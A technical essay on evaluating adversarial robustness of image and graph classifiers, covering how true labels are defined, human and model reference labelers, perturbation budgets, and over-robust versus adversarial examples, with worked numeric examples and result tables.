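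Gosch and colleagues define the true label as the most likely class, given the altered graph and the distribution that produced the clean graphs. This treats the added citations as if they had arisen naturally. A classifier designed for a setting where attackers forge citations might correctly discount them and keep predicting "biology". The actual topic is therefore the better standard for testing resistance to forgery, while the most likely topic is better for testing whether a classifier weighs the evidence correctly.

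The same ambiguity exists for images. When changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, the digit's writer still wrote a 3. But digit recognition normally concerns what the image shows, and people who see only the altered image will answer 5. Some might answer 3 if they saw the original beside it, so what a panel is shown and told partly affects whether its labels reflect what was written or what the image now shows.

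### What each reference needs and gets wrong

| Reference | Needs | Main cost | Typical mistakes | Meaning of "true label" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of people | Inputs that people can read | Human time for every altered input | Guesses, slips and split votes | What the input now shows |
| Bayes optimal classifier | The distribution that produced the data | Working out the formula | None under that distribution, which may not resemble real data | The most likely class given the input |
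| Stronger trained model | Better judgement than the tested model on altered inputs | Computing time | Biases and adversarial examples of its own | An estimate of what the input now shows |
| Rule or edit | Knowledge of which changes alter the answer | Designing the rule or writing the edits | Cases that nobody foresaw | Either, depending on the rule |

The Bayes optimal classifier is the only one of the four that is right by definition, provided the true label means the most likely class. It can still disagree with recorded labels, because the most likely class is not always the actual one. Using it requires the exact data distribution, which researchers know for synthetic data but not for photographs.

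Even a known distribution may not determine the label of an altered input. Suggala and colleagues define Bayes optimality only on the support of the distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that can occur. Outside the support, every labelling counts as optimal, so Bayes optimality doesn't determine the true label. Tramèr and colleagues note that many altered images fall outside the support. Random graph models avoid this problem if every edge has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because every altered graph can then occur.

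People can label images outside the distribution's support, but this takes time. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the labeling by making one set of altered digits and testing every model on it. A search tailored to each model would probably have found more errors, so a shared set is likely to understate the worst-case error rate.

To save labour, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their research group relabel only the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best model had got wrong, together with the clean versions. The clean versions served as a control, since some of these small photographs are hard to recognise even before an attack. Average human accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the attacked versions. For the other 7,371 images, where the model had kept the original label, they assumed that people would agree with it. That is reasonable for estimating how many of the model's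 apparent errors are real. However, any over-robust examples, where the attack changed the true label but the model kept the original one, would be among the images that were not relabelled, so the study could not find them.

A rule takes little work to apply once someone has written it. In Hamdi and Ghanem's tests, for example, the label comes from the object being rendered, so a cup would still be labelled "cup" at an angle from which it looked like a plate. An editor who replaces a few words to turn a favourable review into a hostile one instead changes the label by changing what the text says.

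Rules for deciding the true label are less reliable when nobody checks their results. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes an image of a different digit, shifts and rotates it slightly to match the original, and copies parts of the difference into the original. In the version that limits the number of changed pixels, at least 70 per cent of the human raters agreed on a new digit for only 55 of 100 images. Treating every output as a changed label would have produced many false over-robust examples. The program was useful for proposing images, but people had to decide which images had a new label.

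### Trained models as judges

A trained model can judge thousands of images, so it can serve as the reference during the search. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses three image models for this: CLIP and CoCa, which were trained to match images with text, and a version of ConvNeXt trained for robustness. An image generator alters a test image in small steps that increase the tested model's loss. After each step, the three models vote on whether the image still shows the original class. If the vote fails, the program returns to the last accepted image and stops.

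The score is the tested model's accuracy on the accepted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. ResNet50, a standard image network, scored 30.59 / 76.26, or about 40 per cent, on ImageNet. The program keeps only images whose label the judges consider unchanged, so the score measures a classifier's tendency to change its answer too early. It does not measure over-robustness, because that would require images whose label has changed.

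The judges' biases affect the score. In an experiment with much larger steps, CLIP, acting as the judge, accepted 95 per cent of altered dog images but only 48 per cent of altered primate images. The tested network scored 62 per cent on primates, compared with 27 per cent when the steps were small enough for every image to pass. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to uneven coverage in CLIP's training data, which would mean that CLIP accepted only the easy primate images. But they report no check against human labels, so some rejected images may no longer have shown a primate.

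Zhang and colleagues argue that such bias is preferable to the bias of a fixed test set. Their proof assumes that each dataset's bias is random, independent of the others and zero on average, so pooling many datasets makes the estimate less variable. But pooling does not remove a bias that the datasets share, as when web images all under-represent the same animals. Shared errors also limit voting. If three judges each err 5 per cent of the time, the majority errs only 0.7 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 5 per cent of the time when they all make the same mistakes. A judge may also share mistakes with the model under test, and the test then counts those mistakes as correct.

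Using a neural network as the reference is particularly risky in a search for over-robust examples. The search looks for perturbations that change the label given by the reference g but not the label given by the classifier f, and the easiest way to change a network's label is often an adversarial perturbation. For example, a perturbed image may still show a 3, and f may correctly label it 3, while g labels it 5. The test then wrongly counts an adversarial example for g as an over-robust example for f.

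CLIP can itself be attacked when it is used to judge the true label. When Zhang and colleagues attacked it for 80 steps, the probability it gave the correct class fell from 67 to 18 per cent, and the probability it gave the attacker's chosen class rose from 0.5 to 33 per cent. They suggest hiding the judge's weights and gradients and using several judges. Hiding them may keep outsiders from attacking the judge, but it does not help a tester whose own search is designed to change the judge's answer, so people should check the examples that such a search finds.

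How often model judges agree with people depends on the task. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a judge that reads both images and text agreed with blind human checks on 99.0 per cent of 300 items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.98. In all three disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the human accepted. But the judge received the benchmark's correct answer along with the image, the question and the tested model's answer, so it only had to decide whether two answers matched. That is much easier than deciding whether a perturbation has changed what an image shows.

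Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the harder task of naming the class in each of the 2,629 attacked images without being given an answer. It chose the original label for 44 per cent of them, while the three people did so for about 64 per cent on average. In a pilot, a prompt explaining that some images might have been attacked improved GPT-4's performance by about 5 per cent. This was an early version of GPT-4 with vision, so newer models may do better. Neither study measured how often a model and a person agree that an image's label has changed, which a tester would need to know before replacing a panel with a model.

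### How errors in the reference distort the result

Even a fairly accurate reference can give misleading results if few labels have really changed. Suppose that 10 of 100 altered images have a changed label, and the reference errs on 5 per cent of images either way. On average, it correctly flags 9.5 of the 10 changed images and wrongly flags 4.5 of the 90 unchanged ones. That makes 14 flags, of which 32 per cent are false. The proportion depends strongly on how many labels have changed:

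| Changed labels per 100 images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |

A reference that is good enough for large perturbations may therefore be almost useless for small ones, which rarely change the label.

A two-class model that is right on all 100 clean images and never changes its answer is wrong on the 10 altered images whose labels changed. The test counts 14 over-robust examples, so the model looks worse than it is. The test also counts 5 errors for a perfect model, made up of 4.5 over-robust examples where the reference wrongly reports a change and 0.5 adversarial examples where it misses one. The measured gap between the two models is therefore 9 errors, although the real gap is 10.

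If the tester knows the error rate e, they can calculate the true share of changed labels as (flagged share − e) / (1 − 2e), which here is (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.10. This correction does not identify which flags are false, and it works only if e was measured on similarly altered images. An error rate measured on clean images will usually be too low, because altered images are harder to read.

The reference's labelling errors matter more when a program searches for perturbations that make the classifier fail. If the program tries 20 altered versions of an image and the reference has an independent 5 per cent chance of mislabelling each one, the chance of at least one error is 64 per cent. A search that stops at the first apparent failure will therefore tend to collect the reference's mistakes. Checking the results against a second reference that was not used in the search can catch many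 of them.

### Agreement thresholds and unclear cases

With several raters, a tester can require a minimum level of agreement before accepting a label. Bartoldson and colleagues used four raters, including GPT-4, to check whether an attacked image still fitted its original label. They counted the image as valid if two raters chose that label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. Accepting any single rater's choice, regardless of confidence, would have let in lucky guesses. Four raters guessing at random among ten classes have a 34 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, but only a 5 per cent chance of producing two.

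Tramèr and colleagues asked whether people saw a different digit after the perturbation, and required 70 per cent of them to agree on it. This rule and the one used by Bartoldson and colleagues can give different results for the same votes. If a picture began as a horse, and one of four raters confidently sees a horse while the other three see a dog, the picture is still valid under Bartoldson and colleagues' rule. Under the 70 per cent rule, its label has changed to "dog". If the vote is evenly split, the picture is valid under Bartoldson and colleagues' rule and unresolved under the 70 per cent rule.

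An "unclear" option keeps people from having to guess when they see no class. Unclear answers should be recorded separately from split votes, because votes can also split when each rater clearly sees a class but they disagree on which one. Bartoldson and colleagues make a related distinction among the 727 images they judged invalid. They call 39 per cent of these deceptive. In those images, a majority of people made the same wrong prediction as the model, usually because the attack had created a visible object of another class. The rest were ambiguous and showed no class clearly. If a deceptive image really shows the new class, the model was right to change its answer, while an ambiguous image belongs in the garbage class of Tramèr and colleagues.

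Bartoldson and colleagues removed both kinds from the benchmark, which raised their model's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. With these removed, a model is no longer marked wrong for justifiably changing its prediction, but it isn't marked right either.

Thresholds also discard the images closest to the true-label boundary, where people are most likely to disagree, so the remaining labels are more trustworthy but describe an easier set of images. Suppose 5 of the 10 changed images and 10 of the 90 unchanged ones are unresolved. Only 5 of the remaining 85 have a changed label, so the error rate of the model that never changes its answer falls from 10 to 6 per cent.

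For the pixel-count attack, Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 images had a new label, 34 kept the original one and 18 had no consensus. These counts total 107 for 100 images, so at least one is wrong, but a substantial number of images were clearly unresolved. To compare models, they dropped the 70 per cent requirement and used the most common human answer, which keeps more images but makes the labels less certain. Reporting results under both rules would show how much the conclusion depends on the borderline cases.

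### Training towards the reference's mistakes

A faulty reference does more damage when it is also used in training. Suggala and colleagues consider training that minimises R(f) + λR_adv(f), where R(f) is the ordinary error, R_adv(f) is the adversarial risk relative to the reference g, and λ is its weight. Their main results assume that g is Bayes optimal. They consider this reasonable because people often supply both the training labels and the standard for robustness.

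If g is not optimal, the ordinary error term favours the Bayes optimal classifier, while the adversarial risk term favours agreement with g, even where g is wrong. The result stays close to the Bayes optimal classifier when λ is small and moves towards g as λ grows.

Training to minimise ordinary error plus λ times adversarial risk can favour a classifier that copies g's mistakes, even when λ is small. Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are at point A, where the true label is always "left", and 10 per cent are at point B, where it is always "right". The points are within the perturbation budget of each other, and g labels both "left". A classifier that gets both points right has no ordinary error, but moving from A to B changes its answer while g's label stays the same. Its adversarial risk is therefore 0.9, and its total is 0.9λ. A classifier that copies g has an ordinary error of 0.1 and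 no adversarial risk, so its total is 0.1. The second classifier has the lower total whenever λ exceeds 1/9.

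## Choosing how large the perturbations may be

A tester who has chosen a reference g can use it to find out how far an input has to move before its true label changes. Tramèr and colleagues define this distance as

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : g(x + δ) is a proper class other than g(x) }.

Inputs in the garbage class, such as a grey smear, do not count. The value of ε*(x) depends on the input x, the distance and the reference, but not on the classifier under test. A 3 with nearly closed loops needs fewer new pixels to become an 8 than a 3 with wide openings. A single perturbation budget for a whole dataset can therefore be smaller than ε*(x) for one image and larger for another.

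### Why a misaligned distance leaves no good budget

If testers knew ε*(x) for every input, they could set each budget just below it. This would solve the problem only if the distance were aligned with the true label. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever x₁ has the same label as x and x₂ has a different one, so a single exception makes it misaligned. Pixel distances have many exceptions. For example, one ℓ2 change to an image of a goldfinch replaces the bird with a pineapple, while another of the same size leaves it plainly visible. Tramèr and colleagues expect this in any image dataset with small objects, because hiding a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

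Suppose an input has two coordinates and the true label depends only on the first. The label is "left" if the first coordinate is below 0.2 and "right" otherwise. The clean input is x = (0, 0), so ε*(x) is 0.2. The point x₁ = (0, 0.5) is still "left" although it is 0.5 away from x, while x₂ = (0.2, 0) is only 0.2 away and is "right".

With a budget of 0.15, no allowed perturbation changes the true label, so the test scores every answer correctly. But the budget is too small to include x₁, so a classifier that passes may still answer "right" there, which would be an adversarial example the test misses. A budget of 0.5 includes both x₁ and x₂. A classifier then passes only if it answers "left" at both points, and this answer is over-robust at x₂, where the true label has changed. No budget can include x₁ and leave out x₂, because x₂ is closer. A classifier whose boundary lies exactly where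 the true label changes makes neither mistake, yet it fails the test at 0.5.

A better distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues show (Lemma 4) that building a fully aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance for digits, one labelled image of each digit would be enough to label every new image correctly, because the nearest of the ten examples would always be the one from its own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier would provide an aligned distance, equal to 0 between two images that get the same label and 1 between two that don't. So nobody can expect to find the right distance first and get the classifier afterwards. With the distances now in use, any budget is a compromise, and we have to measure how good it is.

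### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, which requires no new labels. If two classes are at least 2r apart, an image perturbed by less than r stays closer to its own class than to the other. A classifier that picks the nearest class therefore labels every clean image correctly and gives the same label after any perturbation smaller than r.

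The table gives their results in ℓ∞ distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest training images of different classes | Half that distance | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
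| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

Half the distance exceeds the usual budget in every row, so by this measure the budgets look safe. The distances leave out a few images. The SVHN figure, for example, excludes three of 73,257 images because they were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images of different classes in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, were also typically well apart under three norms. A check of 40,000 training images found only four duplicates with different labels.

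These distances show that the budgets do not make the labels in a dataset contradict each other, but not that perturbations within the budget preserve the true label, because a dataset may lack the inputs that lie between its classes. Tramèr and colleagues give this explanation for MNIST. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large dataset prepared in this way might not contain the digits they altered. People read a new digit in about a fifth of the MNIST images that an automated search altered by 0.3. That budget is safe by the measure of Yang and colleagues, because it is below 0.369, half the distance between the classes. A classifier that was robust out to 0.369 would keep the old label on every image in which people read a new digit.

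Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. They argue that close images of different classes must be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. This is a good reason to expect that high robust accuracy is possible on those test sets, but a perturbation can produce an image that is rare or absent in the data.

The ℓ∞ distance also makes separation easy to achieve. Two MNIST images are at least 0.737 apart if any one of their 784 pixels differs by that much, and two images of the same digit can be just as far apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image may be nearer to an image from another class than to any from its own. But small changes to many pixels can add up. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that in a linear classifier, each coordinate contributes little but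 the total can exceed the margin. People may likewise respond to a faint pattern across a whole image, although its ℓ∞ size is tiny.

Class separation has not worked well as a guide to the training budget either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) derived a budget from class separation and compared it with the training budget that gave the best overall accuracy. The best training budget was about twice the derived one on two-dimensional data and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

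### What people see at the usual budget

For CIFAR-10, half the distance between the closest training images of different classes is about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. But attacks at 8/255 already produced the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, or 7.3 per cent of the full 10,000-image test set.

Their estimate that one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label comes from a different calculation. They took the average number of images that people labelled correctly among the 2,629 that fooled the model, and added the 7,371 that the model got right. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46 per cent, or an error of about 9.5 per cent. Part of that error existed before the attack. People were about 25 per cent more accurate on the clean versions of the 2,629 images. If this means percentage points, they still mislabelled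 roughly 11 per cent of the clean versions, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points. The other 6.5 points are close to the 7.3 per cent of images judged invalid, so about 7 per cent seems a fairer estimate of how many images no longer fit their labels because of the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from training runs that varied in model size, amount of data and quality of synthetic images. Their fitted curve levels off near 90 per cent robust accuracy, however much computation is used for training. This roughly matches the human figure, which is suggestive, but the human study was small and the curve describes one family of networks on one dataset.

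Among the invalid images, only the roughly 280 deceptive ones are relevant to ε*(x), because it requires a new proper class and they appear to show one. So for nearly 3 per cent of the test set, ε*(x) appears to be no larger than 8/255, though this share may include photographs that people had already misread when clean. The true share is probably higher, because AutoAttack searched for changes to the model's answer, not the human one, and the study did not check the images on which the model kept its answer.

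The share also depends on which model the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments on ImageNet in which attacked images misled people more easily when the target network had been made robust. The perturbation set is the same in both cases, but an attack on a robust network has to find changes that look meaningful. A budget that caused few problems in tests of less robust models may therefore cause more as models become more robust.

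At larger budgets, the evidence that perturbations can change the true label is clearer. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They also cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) nonetheless tried to train models to be robust at the largest budget possible. On MNIST, they raised robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 from 15 to 90 per cent, measured against the original labels. On CIFAR-10, their model for 32/255 reached only 16 per cent robust accuracy at that budget, and 33 per cent accuracy on clean images.

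Shaeiri and colleagues also note an absolute limit on perturbation size. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of any image the same mid-grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing.

### What Bayes error implies for certified accuracy

Another kind of evidence is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class, as with a photograph that might show a cat or the back of a dog. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend the idea to robustness. Requiring a classifier to give the same answer everywhere around an input in effect spreads that input's label over its surroundings. Near a class boundary the spread labels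 overlap, and Zhang and Sun prove that this spreading never lowers the Bayes error. On Chan, a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, a perturbation budget of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 5.39 to 9.66 per cent.

The blurred distribution can be used to calculate a ceiling on certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the prediction is correct and provably constant within the perturbation budget. The ceiling falls as the budget grows. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, it is 67.49 per cent. The best certified result listed, from 2023, is 62.84 per cent, up from 53.89 per cent in 2017.

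The ceiling limits a classifier's score on the conventional measure, not how often it can be right. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true label changes with certainty at 0, so the Bayes error is zero. With a budget of 0.1, the perfect classifier fails the standard test for every input between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a tenth of the data, and no other classifier fails on fewer. The ceiling is therefore 90 per cent, even though the perfect classifier labels every altered input correctly.

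The figure for CIFAR-10 seems much less secure than the principle. The ceiling is meant to hold for every classifier, but the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack at 8/255, and its accuracy at 2/255 cannot be lower. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so this does not strictly contradict the ceiling. For the ceiling to hold, though, AutoAttack must have missed successful perturbations for at least 6 per cent of the images, despite being allowed perturbations four times as large.

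A more likely explanation is how Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds up the bumps. With 3,072 values per image, the overlap between the estimated classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps. They also proved a far weaker limit based on the ordinary Bayes error. With ten classes, the robust error must be at least 10/9 of the Bayes error, which they estimated at 3.1 to 5.2 per cent for their two image datasets. That limit alone would lower the maximum robust accuracy by less than 6 points.

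Zhang and Sun also reply to the argument from class separation. They argue that photography and compression lose information, so some images have no certain label however far they are from other images. They cite a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators disagreed on more than a third of the inputs. This disagreement is good evidence that some images have uncertain true labels before any perturbation, and those images are likely to have a small ε*(x).

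### A radius that depends on the input

Chowdhury and Urner (2021) show in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that if at most 1 per cent of the data lies within distance r of the Bayes optimal classifier's boundary, the most accurate classifier comes within one percentage point of the best possible robustness score at budget r. The most robust classifier at that budget also comes within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy.

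A slightly larger budget can break this agreement and make a constant classifier score better than the correct one. Suppose half the data are at −0.1 with the label "left" and half at 0.1 with the label "right". At a budget of 0.09, a classifier with its boundary at 0 has no robust error. At 0.11, its robust error is 100%, while a classifier that always answers "left" has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible at that budget.

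A single budget can also be too small for part of the data. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points in the plane, where the label depends on whether the second coordinate is at least 1. The two points on the left have second coordinates 0.9 and 1.1, and the two on the right have 0.9 and 2. The left pair limits the budget to 0.1, although a classifier could stay constant out to 0.55 around each point of the right pair.

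They therefore let the radius vary with x. A classifier fails at x if it mislabels x, or if it changes its answer anywhere inside the largest ball around x on which the Bayes optimal classifier gives a constant answer. The radius of this ball is ε*(x) with the Bayes optimal classifier as the reference. This removes the artificial ceiling, because the Bayes optimal classifier's robust error now equals its ordinary error.

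The Bayes optimal classifier is unknown for real data, so Chowdhury and Urner suggest estimating each example's perturbation radius as its distance to the nearest example with a different label, multiplied by a factor c. If c is at most 1/2, balls around examples with different labels never overlap. In the four-point example, c = 1/2 gives radii of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points drawn from such balls still approaches perfect accuracy as the amount of data grows, provided the input fully determines the label.

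The estimate has the same weakness as the class-separation measurements because it also depends on which examples happen to be in the dataset. On the MNIST training set, c = 1/2 would give every image an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.369, more than the 0.3 at which some digits have already changed. A smaller c would help, but choosing it requires labels for altered images. Even with a perfectly chosen radius, the test covers only a ball, so if the distance is misaligned, it misses adversarial examples farther out, like the one at (0, 0.5).

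### Cutting the perturbation set at the true-label boundary

The adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues avoids that limitation by allowing a generous budget and then removing every perturbation that changes the true label. In the two-coordinate example, a budget of 0.5 with this condition keeps (0, 0.5) and drops (0.2, 0). The removed perturbations are still the ones to search for over-robust examples. On graphs, where the reference can be an exact formula, they also show how often a customary budget changes the true label.

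The drawback is that the tester needs the reference's answer for each altered input. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, observe that the true label is usually unknown, so such experiments have been limited to simple synthetic distributions and studies with human participants. They propose using changes whose effect on the answer is known in advance.

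### Distances that use known symmetries

A point cloud is a list of points measured on the surface of an object. Suppose a cloud contains only (0, 0) and (3, 4). Listing them in the opposite order moves each entry by 5, so the ℓ2 distance between the two lists is √50, or about 7.1, although the object is the same. Schuchardt and colleagues remove such differences by aligning the inputs before measuring:

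d̂(x, x′) = min over t of d(x, t(x′)).

Here d is the original distance and t ranges over the transformations known to leave the label unchanged, in this case all reorderings of the list. The new distance between the two lists is 0. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that this is the largest distance that is the same for all symmetric versions of x′ and never exceeds the original one. The perturbation set then contains every small perturbation followed by any of these transformations.

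Finding the best alignment can be very slow. For graphs whose nodes may be renumbered, deciding whether the distance is below a given bound is NP-hard. But if the classifier gives the same answer for inputs that differ only by a symmetry, the tester can skip the alignment, because an ordinary certificate for small perturbations then covers the whole enlarged set.

Which symmetries apply depends on the task. Ignoring rotation may be sensible for images of cell nuclei, but with handwritten digits it would make a 6 and a 9 the same. The method corrects only the misalignment that comes from the chosen symmetries. A small perturbation that turns one object into another still counts as small, so the tester has to choose a budget for perturbations outside those symmetries.

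### Checking a budget before using it

The following procedure uses the inexpensive checks first and human labels only where they are needed.

1. **Fix the terms.** Write down the distance, the proposed budget, the reference and the meaning of "true label". Decide what share of changed labels would be acceptable. It should be well below the differences between models that the test is supposed to detect. The record model of Bartoldson and colleagues beat its predecessor by about 3 points, while about 7 per cent of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels.

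2. **Rule out budgets that are clearly too large.** Work out the perturbation size that can erase any input, which is 0.5 for ℓ∞ and pixels from 0 to 1. Then remove duplicates and measure the distance from each input to the nearest one with a different label. A budget above half the smallest distance makes some requirements contradictory. A smaller budget has passed only this check and may still change labels.

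3. **Look for changed labels within the budget.** Take a random sample of clean inputs and try to change what each one shows, by hand or by blending it with an example of another class. Also attack a robust model, since random noise of the same size is unlikely to create a new object. Keep the altered inputs on which the model's answer stays the same, because any over-robust examples will be among them.

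4. **Get labels from the reference.** If the raters are people, mix in the clean versions as a control and don't show the two versions side by side. Count new classes, unclear inputs and clean inputs that were already misread separately.

5. **Allow for what the search missed.** If none of 100 sampled inputs changes its label, the rate at which this search succeeds could still be about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A better search might also succeed where this one failed, so the result is a lower estimate of how many labels the budget can change.

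6. **Repeat at several sizes.** For colour photographs, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would be a reasonable series. Use the largest budget that stays within the acceptable share for the standard test. Above it, report adversarial and over-robust examples separately, with the reference's label for every altered input.

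## Measuring on images, with people as the reference

Almost anyone can say which digit or object a picture shows, so images suit a test that uses people as the reference. The earliest experiment described here put no limit on how much an image could be changed. Later ones kept the changes within the budgets for which defences are claimed to be robust.

### Holding the network's response fixed

The 2018 method of Jacobsen and colleagues combines the class scores from one image with the remaining outputs from another, then runs the network backwards on the result. They can do this because they built the network from invertible layers. Such a layer splits its input into halves a and b, keeps a unchanged, and replaces b with b + F(a), where F can be any function, including a small neural network. Subtracting F(a) recovers b.

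Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and F(a) = a/2, so the layer outputs a and b + a/2. The classifier uses only the second output as its score. The image (0.2, 0.6) has outputs 0.2 and 0.7, and the image (0.8, 0.1) has outputs 0.8 and 0.5. Setting the outputs to 0.8 and 0.7 combines the first image's score with the rest of the second image. Running the layer backwards then gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The new image, (0.8, 0.3), resembles the second image but has exactly the same score as the first.

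The method worked on both ImageNet photographs and MNIST, where it changed the digit an image showed without changing any of the ten class scores. It needs no search because a single backward pass produces the new image, and it worked for almost any image.

Robust networks seem to do better than standard ones when the distance is unlimited. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) changed photographs from 12 ImageNet categories as much as possible while keeping a network's response the same. People tended to recognise the resulting images better when the network was a robust ResNet50 than a standard one. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which it was hard to find images that have different true labels but get nearly the same scores from a robust network.

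They point out that this doesn't settle whether robust networks are over-robust, because a network's scores can change while its predicted class stays the same. If the score for "3" falls from 9 to 5 and the runner-up's rises from 1 to 4, the scores reflect the change but the predicted class is still 3.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would make people read a different digit. Their program for the ℓ0 distance, which counts changed pixels, works as follows for an image of an 8:

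1. Collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20 per cent that look least typical. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slanting it up to 20 per cent and resizing it up to 50 per cent.
2. Choose the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the example that Tramèr and colleagues illustrate, it is a 3.
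3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy every possible combination of clusters into the 8. Three clusters give 2³ = 8 candidates.
5. Use an image generator trained on digits to estimate how plausible each candidate is as a member of the new class, and keep the best.

Step 1 lines the digits up so the program doesn't count a shifted stroke as a difference. Steps 3 to 5 remove differences that don't matter. In the example, one candidate still looked like an 8, another was a 3 with extra pixels at the bottom, and a third changed only the part that distinguishes the two digits. On average, this trimming halved the number of changed pixels. The successful images had a median of 25 changed pixels, about 3 per cent of the image, and each took minutes to make.

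For the ℓ∞ distance, the program aligns a target digit in the same way and then moves every pixel towards its value in the target, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. It uses targets that had given convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original digit is a 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

With a limit of 0.4, a black pixel that should be white in the new digit can only rise to 0.4, and a white pixel that should be black can only fall to 0.6. The new strokes are therefore still slightly darker than the remains of the old ones. With a limit of 0.3, the values are 0.3 and 0.7, so the old digit stands out much more.

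### How often people saw a new digit

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All raters agreed on 98 of the study's 100 unaltered images, and over 90 per cent agreed on the other two. An altered image counted as relabelled if at least 70 per cent of raters agreed on a new digit.

| Type of change | Made by | Images | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 0% |
| ℓ0, about 25 pixels | program | 100 | 55% |
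| ℓ∞, 0.3 | program | 100 | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | hand | 50 | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | program | 100 | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | hand | 50 | 88% |

At a perturbation size of 0.4, a person changed the digit more than twice as often as the program did, so the program's 37 per cent mostly reflects how well it searches. The rate for handmade images rises from 26 to 88 per cent, probably because the contrast between old and new strokes falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

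The raters gave about 2,000 answers on altered images. If those were all the answers, the 400 altered images in the table received about five each, and an image needed four of its five raters to reach 70 per cent. An image that 70 per cent of all people would relabel passes that test only 53 per cent of the time, so many borderline images could have passed or failed by chance.

An earlier version of the study helps to explain why the published ℓ0 counts add up to 107. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports 48 images with a new label at the 70 per cent threshold, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus, a total of 100. For ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, it reports 14 new labels and 74 original ones. Yet its summary table gives rates of 55 and 21 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the table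 counts the images on which the new digit got the most votes, in which case the rates at the stricter threshold would be 48 and 14 per cent.

### How often the models followed the change

Tramèr and colleagues scored six models on the images for which the most common human answer was a new digit. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 55, 21 and 37 images. For example, 80 per cent of the ℓ0 set is 44 out of 55.

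The undefended model was a ResNet-18. Two others were adversarially trained, one against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 and the other against ℓ2 changes of up to 2. "ℓ0 Sparse" uses the Fourier transform to defend against changes to a few pixels. ABS (analysis by synthesis) classifies an image by how well a generative model of each digit accounts for it, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

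The first figure in each pair below is conventional robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. The second is agreement with people on the relabelled images. All six models were 99 per cent accurate on clean images.

| Model | ℓ0, 25 pixels | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% / 38% | 8% / 19%* | 0% / 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |
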